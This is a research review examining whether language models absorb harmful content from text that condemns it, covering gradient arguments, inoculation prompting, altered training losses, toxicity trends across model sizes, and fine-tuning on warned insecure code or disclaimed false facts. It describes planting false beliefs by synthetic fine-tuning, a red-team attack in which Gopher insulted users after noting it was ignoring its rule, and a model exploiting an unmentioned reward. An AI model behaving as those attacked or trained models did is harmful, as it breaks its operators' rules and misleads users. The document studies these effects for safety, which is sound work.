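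A condemning article may also supply only part of a method, with the rest in another document. In the chatbot experiment, the best score on a version that required joining two documents was 9%. Later, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reported that models fine-tuned on the invented fact that Kevin likes Python could often answer questions such as "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?", but that it was unclear how this ability changes with size. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found signs that a model has to store each fact twice to join them without writing out its reasoning, which would favour models with more capacity. When the models wrote out their reasoning, storing each fact once appeared to be enough.

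Size alone doesn't guarantee this skill. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining answered about 50% of simple two-step questions correctly, where guessing would give 33%, even with all the facts in the prompt. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports much better results from commercial models that had to answer immediately from memory. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. But Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from parameters.

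### Recipes and attitudes

An experimenter could test for this by asking each copy of a model for the slime recipe, as someone who wants it would, and checking the ratio it gives. The control copy, which never read the recipe, would have to guess. Copies trained on the craft book and on the newsletter could both answer correctly, since both texts contain the ratio. The leakage share could then be close to 1 at every model size, while leakage itself grew with the model's memory. Enkhbayar's results for code with warning labels fit this pattern, though they cover only one model size and the tests did not directly ask for insecure code.

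The view is therefore strongest for facts and procedures, which are equally useful whoever wrote them down. It is weakest for attitudes such as hostility to a group. Slurs and common prejudices are short and frequent, so even a small model has probably learned them, and a larger memory adds little. The harm would be a tendency to bring hostility into ordinary conversation, which better recall of hostile sentences doesn't imply. The flat results for teachers count against the view here, because they concern what a model does unasked after reading statements that conflict with its other training. An argument for a hostile position falls between a procedure and an attitude. A model could learn its steps from a detailed rebuttal and recite them on request without becoming more likely to bring them up unasked.

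Knowledge from a description can still turn into a tendency if later training rewards the behavior described. In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on the chatbot descriptions, then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. The prompt named Pangolin and asked for a film review. Positive reviews earned a small reward, and replies in German earned a much larger one that the prompt did not mention. The model soon replied in German 88% of the time, while a copy not trained on the descriptions did not find the larger reward. The descriptions were neutral, and a condemnation might have had less effect.

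### Holding content without producing it

The main reply to this view is that a model can store harmful content and still produce it only where the frame fits. Training on the newsletter makes the slime recipe more likely after a complaint about a prank, but not necessarily after a question about how to keep children busy. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic model similarly withheld the answer that didn't suit the speaker.

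Measurements of memorisation give this reply some support. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test passages from the 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450 tokens. Much of what the model had memorised therefore could not be extracted unless the prompt closely matched the source. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* likewise reports that models recalled repeated excerpts far better from the beginning than from a random point. But these results concern the exact wording of the context, and don't show that a model distinguishes approving contexts from disapproving ones.

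When a model sees a claim repeated in varied forms, its use of the claim also depends less on any particular context. Training on paraphrases allowed Berglund's models to use a description in prompts unlike anything in their training text, and a widely discussed harmful claim appears in training data in many wordings and frames. Someone looking for the recipe can also prompt the model with the newsletter's opening words. The reply is more convincing about what a model tells ordinary users without being asked than about what a determined user can get out of it.

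Larger models may also need less of the original context to reproduce text they have memorised word for word. Chen and colleagues measured the shortest prompt that still made a model reproduce a memorised passage, as a fraction of the 32 tokens they started with. The fraction generally fell as models grew, with a plateau between about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters in several families and a further drop at 32 billion. The need for context therefore seems to give less protection against reproducing such text as models grow.

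## The case that the training objective matters more than size

The first two views both assume that a model's size determines what it learns from a claim the author condemns. On the third view, training a model to predict the next token does little, at any size, to stop it from repeating the claim in contexts that don't condemn it. The outcome depends on the rest of the training data and on how the loss treats harmful words.

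Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, argues that language models can follow a frame such as "this document is fictional", since they do so easily when the document is in the prompt. Penman says that fine-tuning on the document makes it much easier for the model to neglect the frame. Enkhbayar claims more broadly that co-occurrence dominates interpretation in current architectures, so models learn what tends to follow a context but not why it appeared there. Both claims rest on experiments with small models. Penman's had 8 billion parameters, and Enkhbayar's had fewer.

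### How a condemned claim spreads

Suppose a model trains on the condemned text about beer. For each token, the training program calculates a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely after the words before it. For the claim itself, the words before it are "It is a myth that". The program takes a small step in that direction, but the same parameters also produce the model's reply to a man who has had three beers and wants to drive. The effect on that reply is approximately

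change in log p(claim | his question) ≈ η × (g_frame · g_question).

Here η is the step size, g_frame is the gradient for the claim after the condemning frame, and g_question is the gradient for the claim after the man's question. This is Grosse and colleagues' influence formula without the correction H. *GRACE* (2026) uses the same approximation to choose training data for reasoning. It splits the product into the lengths of the two gradients and the cosine of the angle between them.

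Suppose a step makes the claim 2.7 times as likely after "It is a myth that", and the two gradients are equally long. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the claim becomes about 1.65 times as likely in the reply, rising from 2% to 3.3%. If the cosine is 0.05, it rises only to 2.1%. The approximation is accurate only for small steps, but training takes many of them.

The loss on the condemned text does not penalize this rise. The text contains no reply to a driver, so the loss is the same whether the claim has become likely only after "It is a myth that" or in every context.

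Training a model to predict some text can also make it much more likely to produce text it was not trained to predict. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models memorised some training text word for word even though its gradients were masked, so that no training step aimed to make that text more likely. The paper speculates that this happened because learning to predict an answer from a question can also make the question more likely.

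### Why a longer warning would not be enough

In a 1,000-token document whose first 60 tokens warn that its claims are false, the warning makes up 6% of the tokens the model learns to predict, and the other 94% include the claims. Penman speculates that this imbalance is why fine-tuned models neglect frames.

The warning's weight is probably less than 6%, because warnings tend to use stock wording, which a model soon predicts almost perfectly. If the loss has fallen to 0.1 per token on the warning and is still 2 per token on the rest, the warning accounts for only 0.3% of the document's loss. The warning also remains in the context while the model predicts the rest, but after a few sentences the document itself provides most of the clues to what comes next.

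Even so, the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. A warning twice as long would give the model more practice at writing warnings but would still contain little about how to answer a later question on the topic. Enkhbayar's model had learned to reproduce its warning labels perfectly, yet it still wrote insecure code.

### Where a penalty could come from

Training on other documents can supply the penalty that the condemned text lacks. For example, on a driving school's web page, a learner might ask about driving after three beers and the instructor might say no. If the claim has leaked and now has probability s in that context, the page's loss rises by about −ln(1 − s), which is 0.01 when s is 1%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 2.3 when it is 90%. Training on the page then makes the claim less likely there. Because a large leak raises the loss far more than a small one, contrary documents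 should reduce leakage more easily than they eliminate it.

A simplified calculation shows what the balance depends on. Treat each reply as a choice between making the claim and rejecting it, and let c be the overlap between the condemning context and the user's question, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Let p be the probability that the model already gives the claim after the condemning frame. The claim then stops gaining ground in replies when

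s ≈ c × (1 − p) × (condemning documents ÷ contrary documents).

If c is 0.5, p is 0.6 and the two kinds of document are equally common, s is 20%. With ten times as many contrary documents, s is 2%. With no contrary documents, nothing offsets the rise, and it continues as long as training keeps raising p.

In pretraining, condemnations appear among driving manuals, news reports and forum answers, many of which become harder to predict if the model carries the condemned claim over into them. A fine-tuning set of only condemned passages has no such documents, and the model no longer sees the ones from pretraining. Fine-tuning experiments may therefore overstate how much leakage the same passages would cause in pretraining.

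However, documents that contradict a claim have to resemble the situations in which users ask about it. The web may contain several pages condemning an obscure claim but none where someone asks about it and gets a sound answer. If most forum replies endorse a claim, the next-token loss favours endorsing it in forum replies, no matter how many newspapers condemn it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which contrary examples worked. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it hostile in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 insecure examples that carried a special marker in the user's request and 6,000 secure ones without the marker. The model then gave hostile or harmful replies when the marker was present and normal ones otherwise. Enkhbayar also mixed clean code into every training set, with insecure code as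 a small part of the total, but the warnings still gave almost no protection. Clean data may need to match the harmful examples closely to work.

### Frames that make the harmful words expected

The factor 1 − p in the formula means that training on a passage the model already expects changes it very little. Tan and colleagues used this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths problems, all written in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, often still in capitals. The instruction kept the Spanish from carrying over to ordinary prompts, even though the training data contained no English answers.

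Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same title, sketches the idea mathematically. In their account, training raises a trait until it reaches the level that the training signal rewards, so a prompt that already produces that level leaves the model little to learn.

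A further experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. They first taught a 7-billion-parameter model that an assistant called Bob replies in Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well in the training prompts as the direct instruction about Spanish. A matching prompt about Alice, who replied in capitals, worked less well.

If the explanation is right, the frame's disapproval matters less than how strongly the frame leads the model to expect the harmful words. "DO NOT USE" above a piece of code expresses disapproval, but it probably leads the model to expect insecure code less strongly than an instruction to write it would. An instruction to do harm could therefore confine the harm better than a warning against it. Size could still matter, because a larger model may predict more from a subtle frame. The confinement was incomplete, since Tan and colleagues' models still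 misbehaved on rare occasions and some later prompts about writing code brought the misbehaviour back.

### Changing the loss at a fixed size

If the objective is the problem, changing it should help without any change in size. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, argue that the next-token loss "inherently entangles" understanding text with generating it. Their alternative keeps harmful tokens in the context, where they help the model predict what follows, but changes the loss on the harmful tokens themselves:

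loss = −Σ [log p(token) if the token is harmless; f(token) if it is harmful].

In the masked version f is 0, so training neither rewards nor penalises harmful tokens. In the penalised version f is log(1 − p), so training makes harmful tokens less likely.

Wang and colleagues reran the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for a 1-billion-parameter model, after replacing about 5% of the text with toxic Reddit documents. The model trained with the ordinary loss wrote much more toxic text than any of the others. The internal states of the two models trained with altered losses also distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones better than those of the ordinary-loss model.

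In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the harmful tokens.

| Training | Replies that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Penalised names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model's high rate comes from copying names out of the questions. Both altered losses almost eliminated the names and kept most of the gain in knowledge. The same text therefore had very different effects on models of the same size, depending on the loss.

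However, the method relies on a classifier that labels harmful tokens without regard to stance, so it would treat a slur in a condemnation the same as a slur in a hostile post. The penalised version also made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

Penman's method comes closer to adding the missing penalty for frames. One copy of the model answers questions about the documents with a notice in its prompt that they are fictional. Another copy trains on the documents without the notice, and its loss rises when its answers to the same questions differ from the first copy's. A similar penalty applies to unrelated questions, so that the model doesn't start calling everything fictional. Penman uses these penalties to train an add-on that edits the gradients for new documents. With the add-on, about 91% of answers treated planted claims as fictional, compared with 9% with written warnings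 alone.

These results show that the objective matters at a fixed size, but not that it matters more than size, because Wang et al. and Penman each tested only one size.

### What the view predicts about size

On this view, leakage depends on the mix and order of the training data and on the objective. If these stay the same, a larger model should have about the same leakage share as a smaller one, unless the corpus holds enough contrary evidence for the extra capacity to be useful. Condemnations that appear late in training should leak more than early ones, since fewer contrary documents follow them. Changing the objective should change leakage at every size.

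Research on forgetting offers an indirect test, because forgetting is another way that training on one kind of text changes behaviour elsewhere. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions and then tested their earlier abilities. The larger models started out better, but all three lost earlier abilities as they gained accuracy on the new task, with the same trade-off at each size.

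The training method did change the trade-off. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers preserved far more of its earlier abilities than ordinary fine-tuning on the same task. A method that penalised wrong answers taken from another model did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so a penalty isn't enough if it applies to the wrong text. Nothing in the fine-tuning data penalised the loss of earlier abilities, and on this view size shouldn't help in that case. However, the largest model was only about five times the size of the smallest, and the experiment didn't test sensitivity to stance.

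### Room to keep contexts apart

Those who expect size to matter can accept all of this and reply that greater capacity reduces interference between contexts, so the same penalty separates them more. Neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap, which is known as superposition. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√m, or 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,000. Halving c from 0.5 to 0.25 in the formula above would halve s from 20% to 10% with the same documents.

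*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the loss of toy models with strong superposition falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a comparison with real language models, whose loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power of 0.91, close to the toy models' exponent of 1. The review cautions that the match doesn't identify what drives the loss across a whole network.

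Research on forgetting also offers this reply some support. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues, which found that larger pretrained models forgot less, possibly because their internal representations overlapped less. This finding conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues' result, and neither study tested the same claim in different frames.

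The best support comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which tested a way to remove knowledge from models. The researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and reserved a small part of each network for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish could update only that part, which they deleted after training. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that it could update the whole network, and measured how much Spanish ability survived the deletion. In a model of 64 million parameters, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens left only as much ability as 965,000 tokens (0.7% as many) would have produced in ordinary training. Across models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones consistently retained less Spanish ability.

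Size helped keep two kinds of content apart, but only in networks whose training method already pushed them to separate the two. The larger models also trained on more text, and even the largest was tiny by current standards. Telling Spanish from English is far easier than telling a condemned claim from an endorsed one.

The main weakness of the reply is that the two kinds of overlap have different causes. Random features overlap because a network has limited room, so more width reduces their overlap. A condemned claim and an endorsed one overlap because they share words and a subject, and there is good reason for a model to represent them similarly. In Grosse and colleagues' work, larger models made more connections based on theme than smaller ones did, so the overlap that matters for stance could even grow with size. An experimenter could measure it by calculating the cosine between a claim's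 gradient after a condemnation and its gradient after a user's question, in models of several sizes trained on the same text.

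## How well models of different sizes read stance in a prompt

Researchers can test whether small models miss an author's attitude by putting text in a prompt and comparing how models of different sizes respond. This requires no training, because they can either ask for a judgement or let the model continue the text. Larger models usually judge better, but small models respond to framing more than would be expected if only larger models learned an author's attitude along with the words. Larger models have also often written more hostile text.

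### Judging hostile and indirect language

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) made an early and unusually wide comparison of model sizes in *Scaling Language Models*. Their six models ranged from 44 million parameters to 280 billion (Gopher), and each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection. To test whether the models could recognise toxic comments, the researchers prompted them with some comments labelled as toxic or harmless, followed by a new one to label.

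Each model's score is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With 20 labelled comments in the prompt, Gopher scored about 0.76, while the smaller models did no better than guessing. Gopher still did much worse than classifiers trained specifically for the task.

Recognition therefore improved with size, but "toxic" here meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A model can do fairly well on that test by spotting insults, without distinguishing a commenter who uses a slur from one who repeats it in order to object. Rae and colleagues had no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so their results can't show where in that range the improvement occurred.

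The same gap makes it unclear what produced the models' largest gain on any task, which was in identifying figures of speech. The model with 7.1 billion parameters was right 16.8% of the time and Gopher 52.7%. This task is a little closer to reading stance, because a figure of speech means something other than its literal words. But a model could identify a metaphor correctly without knowing whether the writer approves of what it describes.

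Many condemnations also depend on what the writer leaves unsaid. Someone who answers "three beers won't affect your driving" with "tell that to the traffic police" rejects the claim without explicitly denying it. Linguists call such an unstated meaning an *implicature*. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) tested language models on implicatures with two possible readings and found that most kinds of model did much worse than people.

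The models fine-tuned on instructions, with a new task in each example, did significantly better than the other groups, and their accuracy followed size most closely. Some models with no fine-tuning also improved with size, but the best of them would have needed at least five times as many parameters to catch up. The paper's hypothesis is that the variety of tasks makes the ability appear at smaller sizes. If so, developers can improve how well a model reads stance by adding parameters or by changing its training, and the result of comparing models by size alone depends on how they were trained. The scores are from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how well current models do.

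### What small models already pick up

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, measured how much the wording of a prompt changes what small models write about themselves. Šekrst put ten claims, such as that the model is conscious or is afraid of being shut down, in five frames each. Šekrst then generated 25 continuations for each combination and used keywords to count how many denied the claim. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the gap between the highest and lowest denial rates among the five frames grew from 0.4 percentage points before training to 44.8 points by the end of pretraining.

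Šekrst repeated the test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which has published versions from several stages of training. The table shows the share of continuations that denied the claims, both at the end of the main stage of pretraining and after training as an assistant.

| Frame | Base model | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| A story in which a chatbot hears the question | 53.6% | 35.6% |
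| The claim in quotation marks, with its source to be named | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| A report that someone asked the model | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| The question, after a statement that the model has no inner life | 53.6% | 92.0% |
| Highest minus lowest | 43.2 points | 89.6 points |

The base model showed a difference of about this size within the first billion tokens of training, and the difference persisted through four trillion tokens of pretraining. Small models clearly do respond to frames from early in training.

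It is less clear how much of this counts as reading stance. The lowest denial rate comes from a prompt of the form "The sentence 'I am conscious' was generated by", which isn't a yes-or-no question, so its continuations are unlikely to contain a denial. The fairest comparison is between the plain question and the same question after the statement about having no inner life, where the base model's denial rate rose by 12.4 points. Some of that rise may be repetition, since the added statement contains the word "no" and Šekrst's keywords treated almost any "no" as a denial.

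Assistant training doubled the difference between frames without changing the size of the model. But the effect depended on the chat format, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst removed the markers, the assistant-trained model denied the claims 36.0% of the time after the plain question and 48.8% after the added statement, a gap of 12.8 points that almost matched the base model's. So further training can make a model respond more strongly to a frame in one setting while changing its responses elsewhere very little. Šekrst's results cannot show whether the difference grows with size, because the only larger Pythia model in the study was checked briefly and has no comparable figure.

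Some frames are easy to detect without a language model. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, generated pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In one pair, the first sentence means "She was called [slur]" and the second means "Calling a woman [the same slur] is wrong." They hid the slurs and trained five simple classifiers, which mostly weigh individual words and short strings of letters, to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. They then tested the classifiers on sentence patterns absent from the training set.

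The best classifier labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of the 72 pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It could do this because condemnations contain words such as the Hindi for "wrong" or "don't say". A language model of any size can presumably learn the same cues.

The classifiers did worse when Yadav and Bhardwaj mixed in sexist remarks without slurs and harmless remarks about women. The best one then labelled only 68% of the condemnations correctly and the rest as abuse. The test is also a weak measure of stance because it counts "She was called [slur]" as abuse, although a witness or a sympathetic friend could write the same sentence. The classifiers were therefore detecting words of condemnation and did not have to work out what the speaker thought. A large language model labelled every sentence correctly, but it had helped to write the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat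 its score as an optimistic ceiling. The model marked as borderline two of the patterns that report a slur without condemning it.

Small models can therefore detect frames marked by a stock phrase, such as "It is a myth that". Model size may still matter for frames without one, such as irony or a hostile quotation presented without comment. The results on figures of speech and implicature give this possibility some support.

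### Toxic text as models grow

Better recognition doesn't stop a model from producing toxic text. Rae and colleagues also had each model continue about 10,000 prompts 25 times each. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of short passages from the web. They scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with a classifier called Perspective API. The larger the model, the more closely its continuations matched the toxicity of the prompt. After hostile prompts, toxicity rose with model size until about 7.1 billion parameters, then levelled off. Without a prompt, models of every size produced text with low toxicity, slightly below the level in the training text.

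*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports a less reassuring result for models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The test used 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from the same collection, and toxicity rose steadily with model size after both kinds of prompt. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on the Pythia models, whose training text is public and identical at every size.

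| | Rae and colleagues | Askell and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes (parameters) | 44 million to 280 billion | 13 million to 52 billion | 70 million to 12 billion |
| Training text per model | 300 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens | about 300 billion tokens |
| Prompts | about 10,000 short passages | 1,000 short passages | 5,000 longer passages, in English |
| Toxicity classifier | Perspective API | an open-source detector | Perspective API |
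| Hostile prompts | rises to about 7.1 billion | rises throughout | not separated |
| Harmless or no prompt | flat with no prompt | rises throughout | not separated |
| All prompts together | not the main result | rises throughout | rises to about 2.8 billion |

Jain and colleagues found that Pythia models with at least a billion parameters scored modestly higher than the smallest one, by at least 0.3 times the typical spread of the scores. Between 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters, the difference was at most 0.1 times that spread. They suggest that toxicity is one of the rare patterns that only a large enough model captures, and compare it to memorisation.

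All three studies kept the amount of training text the same across model sizes, so it can't explain the trends within each family. Almost everything differs between families, including the training text and the classifiers. Rae and colleagues trained on a collection with a larger share of books and news than most, while Askell and colleagues used mainly filtered web pages and books, with about 10% Python code. Jain and colleagues warn that the developers of the Perspective API classifier often retrain it, so its scores from different years may not be comparable.

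A model that matches its prompt more closely could also seem more or less toxic depending on the mix of prompts in the test. As an invented example, suppose a small model writes something toxic after 20% of prompts, whatever their tone, while a large one does so after 40% of hostile prompts and 5% of harmless ones. The large model's overall rate would be higher than the small model's if half the prompts were hostile (22.5%) but much lower if only a tenth were (8.5%). However, the mix can't explain the result that Askell and colleagues obtained for non-toxic prompts alone.

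Comparing models across families can hide the rise in toxicity with size. Over all the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015, though toxicity rose clearly with size among the Pythia models. They suggest that size may matter only within a family. This would help explain why some earlier studies, including one by Hoffmann and colleagues, found that larger models were not necessarily more toxic. Differences in output length can also mislead. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models, but its replies averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so there was less text in which toxic content could appear.

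The effect of size was also smaller than the effect of further training. The base models in Jain and colleagues' study averaged 0.281 on the toxicity scale, and the two largest Pythia models scored 0.327 and 0.328. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had safety training, scored 0.078. Among models with safety training, size had no consistent effect. Between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, toxicity fell slightly and then rose slightly in the Llama 2 chat models, while the Tulu 2 family showed the reverse.

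Results are also mixed for harmful content that isn't rude. Rae and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its tendency to associate occupations with one gender, and changing "was" to "is" in the prompt changed the bias they measured. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their models improved between 1.4 billion and 280 billion parameters, although in several other model families the larger models had done worse.

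### Two explanations for the rise

Rae and colleagues think larger models are better at matching the tone of a prompt. Hostile text usually continues in a hostile way, so a model that reads tone more accurately will write more toxic text after a toxic prompt. On this account, toxicity rises because larger models read tone better. The other explanation is that larger models have learned more hostile language and produce it more readily, as we would expect if they learn harmful content however the text frames it.

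The flat result with no prompt favours the first explanation, that larger models read the prompt better, because a stronger tendency to be hostile should appear even without a prompt. The rise after non-toxic prompts in Askell and colleagues' test favours the second, that larger models have a stronger tendency to be hostile, because better reading of a harmless prompt should produce harmless text. Jain and colleagues' result for Pythia doesn't favour either, because they report one average for each model size, and half of their prompts came from documents scoring above 0.5 for toxicity.

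Toxicity classifiers can also give high scores to harmless mentions of some identity groups, as Rae and colleagues note. For similar reasons, they could count a continuation as toxic when it quotes an insult to condemn it. A larger model that wrote more counterspeech might then appear more toxic, and none of the three comparisons distinguishes counterspeech from toxic text.

An instruction to be polite is a better test of whether models act on a frame. Rae and colleagues began each conversation with a text that described Gopher's role and included an instruction "to be respectful, polite, and inclusive", then asked questions based on the same web prompts. Toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upward it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions.

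Askell and colleagues used a longer frame made up of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite and helpful. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The frame reduced toxicity after both kinds of prompt. After toxic prompts, the reduction grew with model size and became much larger at around 12 billion parameters. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that larger models make better use of a frame.

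Part of the difference may come from general skill at handling long prompts. Adding the same conversations to the prompt made Askell and colleagues' smaller models write worse Python code, but made their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters write better code. The conversations seem to have confused the small models, and a short frame might have helped them more. An instruction about manners also differs from a frame around a particular harmful passage, because it tells the model how to behave rather than commenting on what a text says.

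### From reading to learning

These tests show only how models respond to a frame in the prompt. They don't measure the stance gap or leakage, because nobody trained a second copy of any model on the same harmful passages in another frame.

Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with a list of numbers. A model that has the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list won't predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it will quickly pick up the counting pattern. Similarly, a disclaimer that affects a model's output when it is in the prompt may have no effect after fine-tuning on the same document.

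A model can read an instruction in its prompt and still not follow it. Rae and colleagues describe an attack by Perez and colleagues that made the polite version of Gopher insult users and repeat discriminatory jokes. Some replies showed that the model had registered a rule before breaking it, including one that began, "[Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues.]"

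Still, how well a model reads stance limits how much stance can affect what it learns. In the earlier approximation of how a claim spreads, the frame matters only through the gradient for the harmful words after it. If an endorsing frame and a condemning one left a model in the same internal state, the harmful words would produce the same gradients and change the model equally. Training on the frame's own words could make some difference, but it would teach the model little about the claim. A model's failure to read a frame is therefore good evidence that the frame won't affect what it learns about the claim, but a model that reads the frame may still not learn differently because of it. Models of a few hundred million parameters may already read plain frames well enough, but reading irony and implicature may require a larger model or more varied training.

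A method that Askell and colleagues call context distillation shows how a frame can pass from the prompt into the parameters. They took the 4,600-word frame and trained a copy of the model, without the frame, to make the predictions that the original made with it. The quantity that training reduced was

loss = Σ p₀(x | frame) × log [p₀(x | frame) ÷ p(x)].

Here p₀(x | frame) is the probability the original model gives text x after the frame, and p(x) is the probability the copy gives x without the frame. The loss is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. For the larger models, training the copy reduced toxicity about as much as putting the frame in the original model's prompt. After toxic prompts, both methods reduced toxicity more in larger models.

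In this case, the loss rewarded the copy for behaving as though the frame were present, and a larger model had a better response to the frame for the copy to learn. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't provide this reward after a condemned passage. Penman's method for fictional documents adds a similar reward, but only at one model size. Distilling a frame that condemns a particular claim, in models of several sizes, would show whether larger models' better reading of stance also leads to less leakage when the objective rewards it.

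## Warnings and disclaimers in fine-tuning text

To test directly whether an author's stance affects what a model learns, researchers have fine-tuned models on insecure code with warnings and on documents with notices that their claims are false. In most of these experiments, the model learned the content nearly as well with the warnings or notices as without them. Such framing has been more successful at stopping a bad habit in one area from turning into general hostility.

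The models in these experiments range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, but no experiment tested a warning or disclaimer on models of several sizes. Evidence about the effect of size therefore has to come from comparing separate studies or from training text without disclaimers.

### Warnings on insecure code

Adding warnings to the training text barely reduced the amount of insecure code in Enkhbayar's experiment, which also tested milder kinds of text. Enkhbayar fine-tuned each copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one kind of text, then had it write ordinary programs, such as database queries and login code.

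| Training text | Programs with insecure code | Count, if out of 30 | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 16.7% | 5 | 0 |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 25 | 1 |
| Insecure code under warnings | 76.7% | 23 | 0.90 |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, no code | 33.3% | 10 | 0.25 |
| Passing mentions in fiction and news | 23.3% | 7 | 0.10 |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 3 | −0.10 |

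The last column uses the untrained model as the control, so the 0.90 for warnings is their leakage share. With the copy trained on secure code as the control, the share was 0.91.

Every rate in the table is a whole number out of 30, so each copy probably wrote 30 programs, and the counts for plain and warned code differ by two programs. Enkhbayar calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable. With 30 programs each, though, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a real stance gap of 25 points. The evidence for leakage is stronger, because a rise from 5 programs to 23 is too large to be luck.

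Prose that explained a vulnerability without showing code had a much smaller effect, a rise from 5 programs to 10, which could be chance. If the pattern holds up in a bigger test, a developer could avoid most of the leakage by removing the code from a security article and keeping the explanation. The smaller effect fits the view that models mainly take reusable content from condemning text, since the prose covered the same topic with the same disapproval but had no code to copy.

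The copy trained on warnings put a warning on everything it wrote, including the roughly one in four programs that contained no insecure code. It had learned the warning as a normal part of a program instead of ignoring it, so readers could no longer use it to tell whether the code was safe.

How bad this is depends on what counts as harm. If only insecure code without a warning counts, the rate after training on condemned text is 0%, below the untrained model's 16.7%, and the leakage is negative. But someone who asks for a working login page and gets a vulnerable one still does not have what they asked for, and a warning that appears on everything is easy to ignore. Asking the model whether its own code was safe would have been more informative than counting warnings.

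Enkhbayar looked for the cause inside a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into separate features. One feature linked to code execution had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model produced insecure code, with or without a warning, and under 20 when it produced secure code. A simple classifier trained on insecure code without warnings also recognised all of the code with warnings. Enkhbayar concludes that the model represents describing a vulnerability and creating one in the same way.

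The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Both kinds of output contained insecure code, so a feature that responds to the code should be strong in both. The tests show only what the two contexts share, so a model could still have another feature that separates a warning from a recommendation.

### Disclaimers on invented claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) studied how firmly a model believes a false fact planted by training. For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and academic papers, that treated the fact as true. Slocum and colleagues then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

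The 24 facts ranged from plausible news to what the researchers call egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law or that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The trained models repeated most of these claims, used them when writing code or making rough estimates, and kept to them when a second model argued against them over four turns.

Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version described the document as synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

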